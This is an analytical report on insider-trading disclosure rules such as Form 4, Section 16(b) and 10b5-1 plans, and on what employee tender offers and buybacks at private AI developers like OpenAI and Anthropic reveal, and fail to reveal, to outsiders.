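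Insiders at foreign companies did have to file a Form 144 for certain sales, but mostly on paper. The SEC kept the forms in its public reference room for 90 days, and a commercial data firm sent a courier there every day to scan them. *Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable* (Jackson, Taylor and Lynch, 2022) uses 147,739 forms from that firm's database, from January 2016 to July 2021. They cover sales of $495 billion by 37,514 insiders, including about $80 billion at foreign companies.

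One of the forms concerned Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. On 2 November 2020, an entity controlled by Alibaba insiders sold more than $150 million of shares. The next day, Chinese authorities suspended the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and Alibaba's shares fell by more than 8%. There was no Form 4 for the sale, and the only public record of it was this paper form.

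American insiders file Form 144 too, so Jackson and his co-authors could use the same document to compare them with foreign insiders. In the 12 months after an American insider sold, the shares beat the market by an average of 2%. After a foreign insider sold, the shares lagged the market by an average of 5%. The lag averaged 21% for companies based in China and 26% for those based in Russia. The medians were similar, so a few extreme cases don't explain the averages. Jackson and his co-authors estimate that insiders at Chinese companies avoided about $10 billion of losses.

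These numbers are large, but they don't isolate the effect of reporting. Every foreign company in the study was exempt from Form 4, yet insiders avoided losses on balance in only eight countries. If the exemption were the whole explanation, the pattern should be more widespread. Insiders in China and Russia are also largely beyond the reach of US courts, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, so they had less to fear from the insider-trading ban itself.

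The benchmark is also a problem, because subtracting the return on the US market doesn't remove a slump confined to Chinese companies. The US-listed shares of Chinese companies fell steeply in 2021, as Beijing tightened its control of the technology industry, so someone who sold them in late 2020 for an innocent reason would look well informed.

Jackson, Levy and Taylor (2026), in *Rulemaking Petition Pursuant to the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act (HFIAA)*, nevertheless credit their study with leading to the Act's development and passage. The President signed it on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to National Law Review's *New Insider Reporting Requirements for Foreign Private Issuers* (2026). The SEC adopted rules to implement it on 27 February, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Adopts New Insider Reporting Rules for Foreign Private Issuers*. The reporting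 duty took effect in March.

The Act imposes the reporting duty without the recovery of short-swing profits, and it leaves out holders of more than 10% who are not directors or officers. Researchers will therefore soon be able to run a better test than the original study, by comparing foreign executives at the same companies before and after the Act. They can't do so yet because no sale reported under the Act is 12 months old.

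### Taking back the profit

American insiders who file Form 4 also face a penalty for buying and selling within six months, a pattern their reports make visible. *Does Section 16b Deter Insider Trading by Target Managers* (Agrawal and Jaffe, 1995) identifies 1941 to 1961 as a period when nobody enforced any other insider-trading law in the United States.

Agrawal and Jaffe studied managers of companies that were about to be taken over. A manager who knew of a coming merger could expect the share price to jump, and so had a strong reason to buy. But the merger would force the sale of all the company's shares. If the manager had bought less than six months earlier, the forced sale would complete a short-swing trade, and the company could claim the profit. Agrawal and Jaffe found that managers' purchases dropped significantly before merger announcements.

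This is evidence of deterrence in the strict sense, because people with a strong motive to trade held back. Some managers may have held back for other reasons, such as fear of embarrassment if their purchases became known. Reporting would have contributed to that fear too, because they would be embarrassed only if someone found out.

White instead studied trades that escape the six-month rule through a loophole. Since the 1940s, US judges have applied the rule to each class of shares separately. At a company with two traded classes, an insider can buy class A, sell class B two months later, and keep the profit. White found about 1,000 such trades at a few dozen companies. On average, insiders who bought first held for 105 days and beat the market by about 10%, or $30,000. Those who sold first and then bought back avoided a relative loss of about 9%. By comparison, insiders in ordinary studies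 beat the market by 3% or 4% over a year.

These insiders had to report their trades on Form 4 and were subject to the usual ban on trading on inside information, but apparently neither was enough to deter them. The sample is small, and insiders who go to the trouble of trading across two classes may be the ones with the most to gain from it. Still, White's result suggests that publicity alone is not enough, since these insiders continued to profit where no rule made them forfeit their gains.

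Where the six-month rule applies, Form 4 makes it easy to enforce. According to White, lawyers search the filings for profitable pairs of trades. When they find one, an associate buys a small stake in the company, sometimes a single share, and the lawyer writes to the company asking it to reclaim the profit from the insider and pay the lawyer a fee, typically 10% to 50% of the amount recovered. Few cases reach court, because the insider has no real defence. By contrast, the ordinary ban on insider trading requires proof of what the insider knew and intended, and the SEC brings only about 50 cases a year under it.

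An insider can avoid the rule by waiting six months. *Perks or Peanuts* reports a jump in the number of round trips completed just after the six-month limit, and these earned more than twice as many dollars as those completed just before it. Critics conclude that the rule merely delays informed trading. Fox, in *Insider Trading Deterrence versus Managerial Incentives*, replies that the delay deters some informed trades, because an insider who must keep money tied up in one company for six months bears a risk that a diversified investor would avoid. By the same reasoning, the rule also makes holding shares less attractive to managers with no inside information.

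Section 16(b) would have little effect on staff who never buy shares on the market, because it penalises profits from a purchase and sale within six months of each other. A version of Form 4 for these staff would have to deter misconduct mostly through publicity and the general ban on insider trading.

### Plans, gifts and late forms

A 10b5-1 plan protects only executives who had no inside information when they signed it. Alan Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that insiders who used plans timed their sales better than colleagues who didn't. Their sales tended to come after good performance and before bad. A substantial share of plans began shortly before bad news, and insiders tended to cancel plans early when good news was coming. Cancelling a plan avoids the law against trading on inside information because the insider makes no trade.

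David Larcker, Bradford Lynch, Phillip Quinn and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, examined sales under some 20,000 plans and identified three warning signs:

- The first sale comes soon after the executive adopts the plan.
- The plan provides for only one sale.
- The executive adopts the plan and starts selling before the company announces that quarter's earnings.

A plan with any of these features resembles an ordinary decision to sell now. Sales under such plans preceded much larger falls in share price than other companies in the industry had. Yet before the SEC added its checkbox to Form 4, such a sale could look the same on the form as one under a plan that had run for two years. Some executives used footnotes to point out that a plan existed.

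The SEC's 2022 reforms addressed the warning signs fairly directly. Directors and officers must now observe a cooling-off period, waiting at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading under it, and in most cases until after the results for the quarter in which they adopted it. Most people are limited to one single-trade plan in any 12 months. An executive with inside information that will stay secret for four months can still sign a plan and wait, but would have to certify falsely that they had none.

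Some companies had been announcing executives' trading plans voluntarily. According to older theory, informed insiders had no reason to do this, since they gain nothing by warning the market. Henderson, Jagolinzer and Muller argue that this theory left out lawsuits, because announcing a sale beforehand can help an insider defend it later. Since disclosure may protect a seller as well as expose one, the people who disclose most don't necessarily have the least to hide.

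Gifts gave executives another way to benefit from well-timed trades without reporting a sale. In the United States, a donor who gives shares to charity can usually deduct their market value on the day of the gift from taxable income. Suppose an executive donates $1 million of shares one week before the price falls by 30%. The deduction is $1 million instead of $700,000, which saves the executive an extra $111,000 at a tax rate of 37%.

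*Insider Giving* (Burcu Avci, Cindy Schipani, Nejat Seyhun and colleagues, 2021) used records going back to 1986 and found suspiciously good timing in gifts by large shareholders, who might have received tips from inside the company. It also found signs that some donors had falsified the date. As with options, a donor who has months to report a gift can look back, pick the most favourable day and report that as the date of the gift. The new two-day deadline for gifts directly targets this backdating, but it doesn't stop a donor from making a real gift today because of what they know about next week.

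An insider may also file late, as about a fifth of the chief executives in Heron and Lie's sample did. For years this carried little risk. In September 2023 the SEC charged six officers, directors and major shareholders with repeatedly filing late. It also charged five companies with contributing to insiders' filing failures or not reporting them. A year later it announced penalties totaling more than $3.8 million against 23 people and companies, some for late reports of large shareholdings rather than late Form 4s. The SEC didn't have to prove intent to hide anything, since a late form is a violation whatever the reason.

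The individual penalties in 2024 ranged from $10,000 to $200,000. The largest is less than 0.3% of a $75 million sale. Such fines probably persuade busy executives to have someone competent handle their filings, but they would not deter someone with valuable inside information, who has more to fear from an insider-trading charge.

### A model of trading under disclosure

Even if everyone files on time, an insider who knows that each trade will become public can still plan around the disclosure. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001) showed how in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*. They started from Albert Kyle's standard model (1985), in which one insider knows what a share is really worth and trades it over several rounds. Outsiders also trade, for reasons unrelated to its value. Dealers see only the total order in each round and set the price at their best estimate of the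 share's worth. Because the insider's orders move the price, the insider profits more by trading gradually and hiding those orders among the outsiders'.

Huddart and his co-authors added a rule that the insider must publish the trade after each round. If the insider followed a fixed formula, such as selling 700 shares for every dollar by which the share was overpriced, anyone could calculate the true value from the report, and the secret would be worthless from the second round on. The insider therefore randomly varies the number of shares traded, sometimes selling more than the information justifies and sometimes less.

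The solution is short when there are two rounds. These formulas are the one-insider case in *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011), which agrees with the original. Let *v* be the true value, *p*₀ the starting price, *S* the standard deviation of the value as outsiders see it, and *U* the standard deviation of outsiders' orders in each round. Purchases are positive and sales are negative.

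- The price moves by λ = *S* / (2√2 *U*) for each share in the total order.
- The insider's first trade is *x*₁ = (*v* − *p*₀) / 4λ + *z*, where *z* is random with mean zero and standard deviation *U*/√2.
- When the insider reports *x*₁, dealers reset the price to *p*\* = *p*₀ + 2λ*x*₁.
- The second trade is *x*₂ = (*v* − *p*\*) / 2λ, with no random part, because no later round remains to protect.

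In this example, a share is priced at $100, *S* = $10 and *U* = 10,000 shares. Each 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by about 35 cents, and the later report of an insider's sale brings the total fall to 71 cents per 1,000 shares. The insider knows the share is worth only $90. The table shows results for four possible values of the random part, assuming for simplicity that outsiders' orders cancel out in both rounds. The gain is what the insider receives above $90 a share.

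| Random part (shares) | Sold in round one | Price in round one | Price after the report | Sold in round two | Price in round two | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7,071 | 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 14,142 | $95.00 | $70,711 |
| +3,000 | 4,071 | $98.56 | $97.12 | 10,071 | $93.56 | $70,711 |
| 0 | 7,071 | $97.50 | $95.00 | 7,071 | $92.50 | $70,711 |
| −5,000 | 12,071 | $95.73 | $91.46 | 2,071 | $90.73 | $70,711 |

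The last column shows why the insider is willing to trade at random. A bigger first sale earns more immediately but lowers the starting price for the second round, and the two effects cancel exactly. In general, the expected gain is (*v* − *p*₀)² / 4λ whatever the first trade is, so randomizing that trade to disguise it doesn't reduce the insider's expected gain.

The random part can reverse the first trade. In this example, it exceeds 7,071 shares about one time in six, and the insider then buys shares they know are overpriced before selling more of them later. Someone who read only the first report would take the purchase as a sign of confidence.

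Disclosure still helps outsiders. Without it, the same insider would expect to gain about $87,800, so reporting cuts the expected gain by 19%. Prices also become accurate sooner. After the first round and its report, outsiders have half of their original uncertainty about the value (measured as variance), compared with 69% without disclosure.

Later work has changed some of the assumptions. When several insiders know the same fact, each hurries to trade before the others do, so the price reflects it faster. *Impact of heterogenous prior beliefs and disclosed insider trades* (Gong and Liu, 2011) summarises work by Zhang in which a cautious insider reveals the information slowly.

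The model's assumptions also favor the insider, who knows the value exactly, pays nothing to trade, and faces no legal risk. A real executive who bought and sold at random would risk owing money to the company under Section 16(b) and would have trouble explaining the pattern to the SEC. Few insiders probably trade at random. A more realistic way to disguise a sale is to make it look like everyone else's, by selling a modest part of the holding in the usual month, under a trading plan, when colleagues are also selling.

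Prompt reporting is thus most effective against abuses that depend on delay, such as a backdated option, a gift with a convenient date or a private sale that stays hidden until the bad news is out. It does much less to deter a sale that would look ordinary however soon the public saw it. The model also implies that reporting is a weaker deterrent for staff who can sell only occasionally. In the model, disclosure hurts insiders because the report of their first sale worsens the price they get for the second. An employee with only one chance to sell has no second sale, so a report published afterwards takes away none of the gain.

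## How do staff sell shares in a private AI developer, and what can a sale tell an outsider?

Staff at a private AI developer can usually sell shares only in sales the company arranges, typically once or twice a year. The company also decides who may sell and how much, and it agrees on the price with the buyer. At a listed company, insiders make most of these choices themselves, and researchers study those choices in Form 4s for signs of inside knowledge.

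### Selling needs permission

A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange. When Anthropic applied to list, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that its Class A shares had never had a public market. An employee could in theory look for a private buyer, but the shares come with restrictions.

In a notice about unauthorized trades, OpenAI (2025) warned that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. The rule also covers pledging the equity as security for a loan. Anthropic (2026) published a similar warning in February, when it was still private. Under its bylaws, any sale its board has not approved is void.

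According to OnlyCFO, a finance newsletter, a "voidable" sale stands until one side cancels it, but a "void" sale never legally took place, so the buyer owns no shares, even if they paid for them.

Some firms have nevertheless offered ways around the restrictions. One is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the shares and sells stakes in itself. Another is a forward contract, in which the employee takes money now and promises to deliver the shares later. OpenAI's notice covers both. Anthropic's warning named eight trading platforms, including Forge and Hiive. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) concluded that many people may believe they own Anthropic shares when they don't. The company's own records would not show a sale made in these ways, so even the company could not produce a complete list of who had sold.

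### From approval to payment

The permitted way for staff to sell shares is through a tender offer. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, describes this as a structured window in which current and former staff may sell vested shares at a price the company helps to set. OpenAI's late 2024 offer can serve as an example because a source gave its terms to Fortune, where Goldman (2024) reported them in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*.

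The company first approves the sale and decides how much stock to include, in this case $2 billion worth. It also finds a buyer. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion. Sometimes the company buys the shares itself. Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares* points out that such a buyback, unlike a sale to outside investors, uses the company's own money.

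The price was $210 a share for everyone. It matched the $157 billion valuation at which OpenAI had raised money from investors in October.

Sellers had to have received the stock more than two years earlier. About 400 current and former employees qualified, and the company then employed more than 2,000 people, so most staff could not sell. Anthropic's 2026 offer required only one year at the company, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026).

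Eligibility rules give a company some power over people who have left. OpenAI's earlier offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalized those who joined competitors, but OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that it had dropped this policy. Goldman noticed that the change apparently let three Anthropic leaders who had left OpenAI in 2021, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, sell any OpenAI stock they still had. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its staff were doing so. Form 4 reports would not have revealed such sales even if both companies had been public, because insiders report only their holdings in their own company.

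Each eligible person could sell up to $10 million of stock and had until 24 December to decide whether and how much to sell. If staff offered more than SoftBank had agreed to buy, current employees would still sell everything they had offered. Former employees would share what was left, with a guaranteed minimum of $2 million each.

Suppose current employees had offered to sell $1.1 billion of stock and former employees $900 million. SoftBank would have bought all of the current employees' stock, leaving $500 million for former employees. If OpenAI had cut each former employee's offer by the same proportion, someone who had offered $9 million of stock would have sold $5 million. A public record of the sale would show $5 million, although the person had tried to sell $9 million.

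Finally, the buyer pays and the company updates its register of owners.

Until OpenAI restructured in 2025, its staff held and sold profit participation units rather than ordinary shares. The Information described these units as essentially rights to OpenAI's future profits. Investors bought them from staff in a 2023 offer that implied a valuation of about $27 billion. Staff sales up to and including October 2025 were of these units, though press reports often call the units shares or stock.

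### The record so far

Almost everything outsiders know about these sales comes from journalists with unnamed sources. The largest sale to outside investors, by OpenAI staff in October 2025, first became public in August, when *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that talks were under way. In September, *OpenAI Expands Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500B Valuation* (Channelchek, 2025) reported that OpenAI had increased the amount staff could sell. On 2 October, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported that the sale had closed, citing a person familiar with it.

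The public also learned of Anthropic's 2026 offer through one unnamed person, cited on 4 February in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The offer closed in April. In June 2026, HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* relayed a count by The Information that included Anthropic's earlier sale, a 2025 buyback. News of OpenAI's latest buyback came in August 2026. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 covered it in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), which also cited people familiar with the deal.

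| Offer | Amount sold | Valuation | Buyer | Account of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not reported | About $27 billion | Outside investors | The Information |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | CNBC in November, then Goldman in December |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not reported | $58 billion | Anthropic | HR Reporter |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | $1 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | Clark |
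| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Group of investors | Ghaffary |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Less than the $5–6 billion investors wanted | $350 billion | Outside investors | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | 金融界 |

The table leaves out some smaller deals, such as SoftBank's purchase of about $240 million of stock from a small group of current and former OpenAI staff in spring 2025 (Mascarenhas, *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*). By June 2026, The Information had counted at least eight OpenAI sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion to employees. The August buyback takes the total to about $16 billion.

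SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, let its staff sell shares twice a year before it listed on Nasdaq. Mascarenhas puts one December sale at $1.25 billion, citing Caplight, which collects data on private share trades.

HR Reporter linked OpenAI's planned 2026 offer to a valuation of $730 billion, and later reports gave $852 billion. The two figures are consistent because only the higher one includes the $122 billion that investors put into OpenAI in March. The price per share would be the same at either valuation.

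Other sources do conflict. Smalera cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that staff at US startups sold $18.4 billion of stock in tender offers in 2025. The Information, using data from Carta, which runs such offers for companies, put sales by private-company staff at $1.7 billion that year. Carta's figure must cover only part of the market, since OpenAI's staff alone sold $6.6 billion in October. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* wrongly describes the October sale as funding for OpenAI's research and computing, although the money went to the people who sold.

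### Who sold in October 2025?

For seven months, outsiders knew the total but had no breakdown by seller. On 10 May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published some details from people familiar with the sale, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft-Backed OpenAI Allowed Employees to Sell Up to $30 Million* (2026). More than 600 current and former employees had sold shares, and about 75 had sold the maximum of $30 million each.

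Those 75 people therefore sold about $2.25 billion in shares, and everyone else sold $4.35 billion. If there were exactly 600 sellers, the other 525 sold an average of $8.3 million each, or somewhat less if there were more sellers. About one seller in eight had reached the cap, and this group received about a third of the money.

Smalera notes that some coverage in May gave a valuation of about $400 billion. The $500 billion figure is better supported, because both Bloomberg and CNBC reported it when the sale closed.

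Accounts of the Journal's article also differ on why OpenAI had raised the cap from $10 million. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* attributes the change to frustration among top researchers and engineers who could not sell more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out*, investors asked for it. Frustration among researchers would suggest that some of the best-informed people at OpenAI wanted to sell a lot more than $10 million, while a request from investors would show only that the investors wanted to buy more.

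Even after the Journal's report, the public record contained far less than a set of Form 4s would. The reports gave no names, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much stock any seller kept. The size of one large stake became public only because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion. At a listed company, he would have had to report it on a Form 3.

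### What a cap hides

If OpenAI's staff had filed Form 4s in October 2025, about 75 of the forms would have shown a sale of $30 million, the most each person could sell. An outsider could have learned very little from those forms about how much the sellers wanted to sell. Someone who wants to sell an amount *w* under a cap *c* sells whichever is smaller. A sale below the cap therefore equals *w*, provided the company hasn't scaled back the order. When the sale equals the cap, the outsider learns only that *w* was at least that much, and statisticians call such data censored.

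Here are four invented employees who took part in the sale:

| Employee | Eligible stock | Wants to sell | Sells | Share of eligible stock sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $31 million | $31 million | $30 million | 97% |
| Eli | $300 million | $31 million | $30 million | 10% |
| Farah | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million | 10% |
| Gus | $300 million | $12 million | $12 million | 4% |

Eli wants to buy a ranch and diversify some savings. Farah has lost faith in the company and wants to sell every share, but their forms would be identical. If the shares traded on an exchange, Farah could sell ten times as much as Eli, and anyone reading the filings would notice.

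At listed companies, comparing a sale with the seller's total holding helps to identify informed trades. Here, that comparison distinguishes Dana from Eli and Farah, but not Eli from Farah. The problem is worst for the people with the most stock. A holder with a stake as large as Brockman's who sold the maximum would sell a tenth of 1% of it, however much they wanted to sell.

Gus's form is more useful. Gus could have sold $30 million but sold $12 million, so Gus was content to keep the rest, at least until the next offer. An eligible employee's decision to sell nothing would be informative in the same way, but that employee would not file a Form 4, so an outsider could not distinguish them from a recent hire who wasn't allowed to sell.

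Moneywise reports that some employees who reached the cap moved leftover shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity and let the donor claim a tax deduction immediately. This suggests that at least some of the 75 were willing to part with more than $30 million of stock. They weren't necessarily pessimistic, because a donor who expects the shares to rise may still want the deduction now. A Form 4 would list the transfer under the code for gifts, but the press reports of October 2025 didn't mention it.

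### Everyone sells on the same day at the same price

In an ordinary insider sale, the date and the price can both be revealing, because the insider had some choice over them.

More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, all at one price and in the same few weeks. An engineer who discovered a serious fault in a model that June could not have sold through the offer until it opened in September, and would then have sold alongside hundreds of colleagues who knew nothing about the fault. Their forms would all show the same date, so the date would not distinguish the engineer's sale from the others.

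The methods that researchers use to find informed sales would give misleading results here. One method looks for several insiders selling at about the same time, which happens in every tender offer by design. Another is the calendar rule that Cohen and colleagues used to separate routine traders from opportunistic ones. OpenAI's main offers ended in December 2024, October 2025 and around August 2026. Because the months differ, the rule would class everyone who sold in all three as opportunistic, even though OpenAI chose the dates.

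An outsider can learn something about the company from the date. One reason to hold an offer is to keep staff, and Clark and Ghaffary both connect the October 2025 sale to Meta's efforts to hire OpenAI's researchers. Another is to help employees pay tax, which HR Reporter explains they may owe on their stock before they can sell any of it. Smalera argues that companies now use regular tender offers as a form of pay. If that is right, selling in an offer is closer to collecting a bonus than to betting against the company, though Smalera's employer, Augment, does business in private shares and so has an interest in the subject.

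A board might also time an offer using what it knows about the months ahead. Outsiders would then have reason to examine the board's decision, but they would learn nothing from the timing about the individual employees who accepted.

Two deals at OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2025 show how little sellers control their timing. SoftBank bought $1 billion of stock from staff at a valuation of $300 billion, shortly before a larger group of investors bought at a valuation of $500 billion. Clark reports that talks over the SoftBank deal had started earlier. A list of trades would not show this, so the staff who sold to SoftBank would look badly informed for accepting 40% less.

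A fixed price also makes it harder to tell what a seller thinks the shares are worth. An investor who sells a listed share at $90 could have waited a week for a better price. An employee offered $210 in a tender may think the share is worth $250 and accept anyway, because nearly all their savings are in one company and the next offer could be a year away. The sale shows that the employee preferred cash at that moment, but not that they thought the price was too high.

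### Reading the total

Individual sales reveal little, but their total might be more informative. When Babenko and Sen added up thousands of purchase decisions by staff at listed companies, they found that the totals predicted returns. The obvious figure for sales is take-up, the amount staff sold as a share of the amount they could have sold.

According to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025), a copy of a CNBC article, OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, and staff sold $6.6 billion, or 64%. CNBC's source called selling less than the limit a sign of confidence in the company's long-term prospects, and Ghaffary's source suggested the same. Both sources were anonymous and close to the deal, and they may have had reasons to prefer that interpretation.

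They could be right, depending on what the $10.3 billion was. It may have been the total that eligible people could sell under the personal cap. In that case the 75 people at the cap sold all of their $2.25 billion, and everyone else sold $4.35 billion of a possible $8.05 billion, or 54%. Many people would then have kept stock they could have sold. Or the $10.3 billion may have been a limit that OpenAI agreed with the buyers, with no close link to what staff held. If eligible staff could sell only, say, $7 billion under their caps, they sold 94% of it, which would look more like staff hurrying to sell. The news reports don't settle which it was.

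The cap also makes take-up harder to interpret because it limits sales regardless of how confident staff are. OpenAI had authorized another $3.7 billion of sales that never took place, enough for each of the 75 to sell a further $49 million, but the cap stopped them. Had the cap stayed at $10 million, they would have sold $750 million instead of $2.25 billion. Total sales would have been at most $5.1 billion, and take-up would have fallen below 50%. Someone reading take-up as a measure of confidence would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's staff were more optimistic.

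Anthropic's staff also sold less than they could have in its early 2026 offer, when investors were ready to buy as much as $6 billion of stock. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* links to a Bloomberg report that employees had held on to shares ahead of the stock market listing. The Chinese account of OpenAI's buyback cites a similar explanation from The Information, that some of Anthropic's staff expected a better deal after the listing.

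Waiting for a listing requires some confidence, since the price could fall in the meantime. But it is a weaker sign of confidence than refusing the last chance to sell for years, because an employee who expects to be able to sell freely within a year gives up little by turning down an offer now. If employees turned down the offer mainly because they expected a listing, many of them should sell once the lock-up ends.

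Anthropic's staff may also have turned down the offer because its price was already out of date, which they could have judged from the company's growth without knowing any secret. Bloomberg reported the $350 billion valuation at the start of February, and the offer closed in April. By mid-June Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $900 billion, according to HR Reporter, and its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion.

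OpenAI's valuation more than tripled between its offers of late 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic's rose sixfold between May 2025 and early 2026. Staff who refused to sell in an earlier offer did very well, so they may also hold on again simply out of habit or because they expect the gains to continue.

OpenAI's buyback of August 2026 is even harder to interpret. Staff sold about $7 billion of stock, but an outsider can't calculate take-up without knowing how much OpenAI had authorized. By then OpenAI was also leaning towards postponing its own listing until 2027, according to the Chinese report. A delay gives staff a reason to sell now, whatever they think of the company. Since OpenAI was the buyer, its remaining owners bear the loss if the $852 billion valuation proves too high, as shareholders did when executives at listed companies sold stock privately to their employers before 2002.

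Comparing groups of staff would avoid some of these problems, because everyone in an offer faces the same price, cap and prospect of a listing. If safety researchers sold 90% of the shares they were allowed to sell, and product engineers with similar stakes and years of service sold 40%, neither the price nor the listing date could explain the gap. It might still have an innocent cause, such as more safety researchers planning to give money away. No AI developer has published such figures.

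Comparing a sale with the same person's earlier sales could also help. An employee who sells 10% of their eligible stock in each of three successive offers and then all of it in the fourth has changed their behavior, and the company's choice of date and price doesn't explain the change. But this comparison works only for people who sell less than the cap. Farah might sell the maximum in all four offers, out of caution in the first and out of alarm in the fourth, and every form would show $30 million.

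## Why does Section 16 not reach private AI developers?

OpenAI's directors and executives don't file Form 4s because Section 16 covers only companies with a registered class of shares, and OpenAI has none. OpenAI's August 2026 buyback valued the company at $852 billion, yet executives at listed companies worth less than a thousandth of that have to file.

### Two routes to registration

According to the SEC's guide for companies, *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company must register if it lists shares on a US exchange. An unlisted company must register too once its total assets pass $10 million and one class of its shares has at least 2,000 holders "of record", or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are people and institutions that the SEC considers able to protect themselves in unregistered deals. An individual usually qualifies with an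 income above $200,000 a year or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home.

Any frontier developer far exceeds the asset threshold, so whether it must register depends on its number of holders. The company counts them on the last day of its financial year and, if there are enough, has 120 days to register. If it had 2,000 holders on 31 December 2026, it would have to register by 30 April 2027. If it had 2,500 in June but only 1,900, all accredited, on 31 December, it would not have to register.

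A company that registers its shares because it has too many holders must publish financial reports, and its insiders must file Form 4s, even if the shares are not listed on an exchange.

### Who counts as a holder?

In general, a holder of record is anyone the company's register names as an owner. The exceptions are in *Definition of securities “held of record”* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules. An organisation counts as one holder, however many people have money in it. A company may also leave out anyone who received their shares as pay, if it issued the shares under one of the exemptions private companies normally use for this.

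Here is the count for an invented AI developer whose outside investors are all accredited. The last column shows the count under the pre-2012 rule if the staff own shares, not unexercised options.

| Who has a stake | Number | Counted today | Counted before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and former staff paid in shares | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Venture funds and companies | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Investors in three special-purpose vehicles | 2,700 | 3 | 3 |
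| Wealthy individuals | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 8,880 | 183 | 6,183 |

Nearly 9,000 people and organisations have a stake in this company, but it has only 183 holders of record, less than a tenth of the number that would require it to register. That threshold is the same whether the company is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion.

If a company knows, or has reason to know, that people are using a vehicle primarily to get around the registration rules, it must count the investors behind it. The invented company would then have 2,880 holders and would have to register. But the word "primarily" weakens this safeguard considerably, because a vehicle can have other purposes. Alon-Beck and Livingstone, in *Mythical Unicorns and How to Find Them*, call the treatment of these vehicles a loophole that lets startups raise large sums and stay private longer. They also describe venture investors using vehicles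 to put more money into a startup, which is the kind of ordinary business reason a company could give if the SEC challenged it.

### The 2012 change

Before 2012, the threshold was 500 holders of record, accredited or not, according to the SEC. Employees who owned shares counted, so a startup that paid its staff in shares could cross the threshold just by hiring. The SEC had eased this problem in 2007 by exempting many employee stock options, but not the shares that employees got by exercising them.

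Congress went much further in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012. The Act raised the main threshold to 2,000 shareholders, kept a threshold of 500 for those who are not accredited investors, and stopped counting people who received their shares as pay. In 2016, the SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* set out the detailed rules, which let companies exclude current and former employees, directors, some consultants, and relatives who receive the shares as a gift or in a divorce.

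The exclusion can help a company avoid registration, but it doesn't help a registered company end it. To end a registration that was triggered by the number of holders, a large company generally needs fewer than 300 holders, including employees. If the hypothetical developer registered, its 6,000 employee shareholders would keep it registered even though it had only 183 other holders.

The exclusion also ends when an employee transfers the shares to an outsider, and the SEC then requires the company to count the new owner. If 1,817 of the invented developer's staff each sold some shares to a different accredited buyer, the company would reach 2,000 holders and have to register. If the buyers were not accredited, 500 such sales would be enough. Sales by all 1,817 to a single new investor would raise the count only from 183 to 184, and sales to the company would not raise it.

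Tender offers and buybacks work in this second way, with many sellers and few buyers. OpenAI forbids staff to sell without its consent, and a restriction like this helps keep a company below the holder count at which its executives would have to report their own trades. That may not be why OpenAI imposes it, because companies have other reasons to control who owns them.

### The rules that do apply

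Private shares are still securities, so Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, covers their purchase and sale. It forbids false statements about important facts, and half-truths that leave out what a listener would need to avoid being misled. It also underlies most insider-trading cases. An OpenAI engineer who sold shares to an outside investor while concealing a serious fault in a forthcoming model could therefore face a claim, although no Form 4 would record the sale. Such a claim would be harder to make in a buyback, because the buyer is the company, which may already know about the fault.

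A second set of rules, Regulation 14E, governs how buyers conduct tender offers. An offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days, so that holders have time to consider it and take advice. On 16 April 2026 the SEC (2026) cut this minimum to 10 business days for a private company that buys its own shares for cash at a fixed price. The company must tell holders about a change in the price, or a significant change in the amount, by 9 a.m. on the fifth business day before the offer closes.

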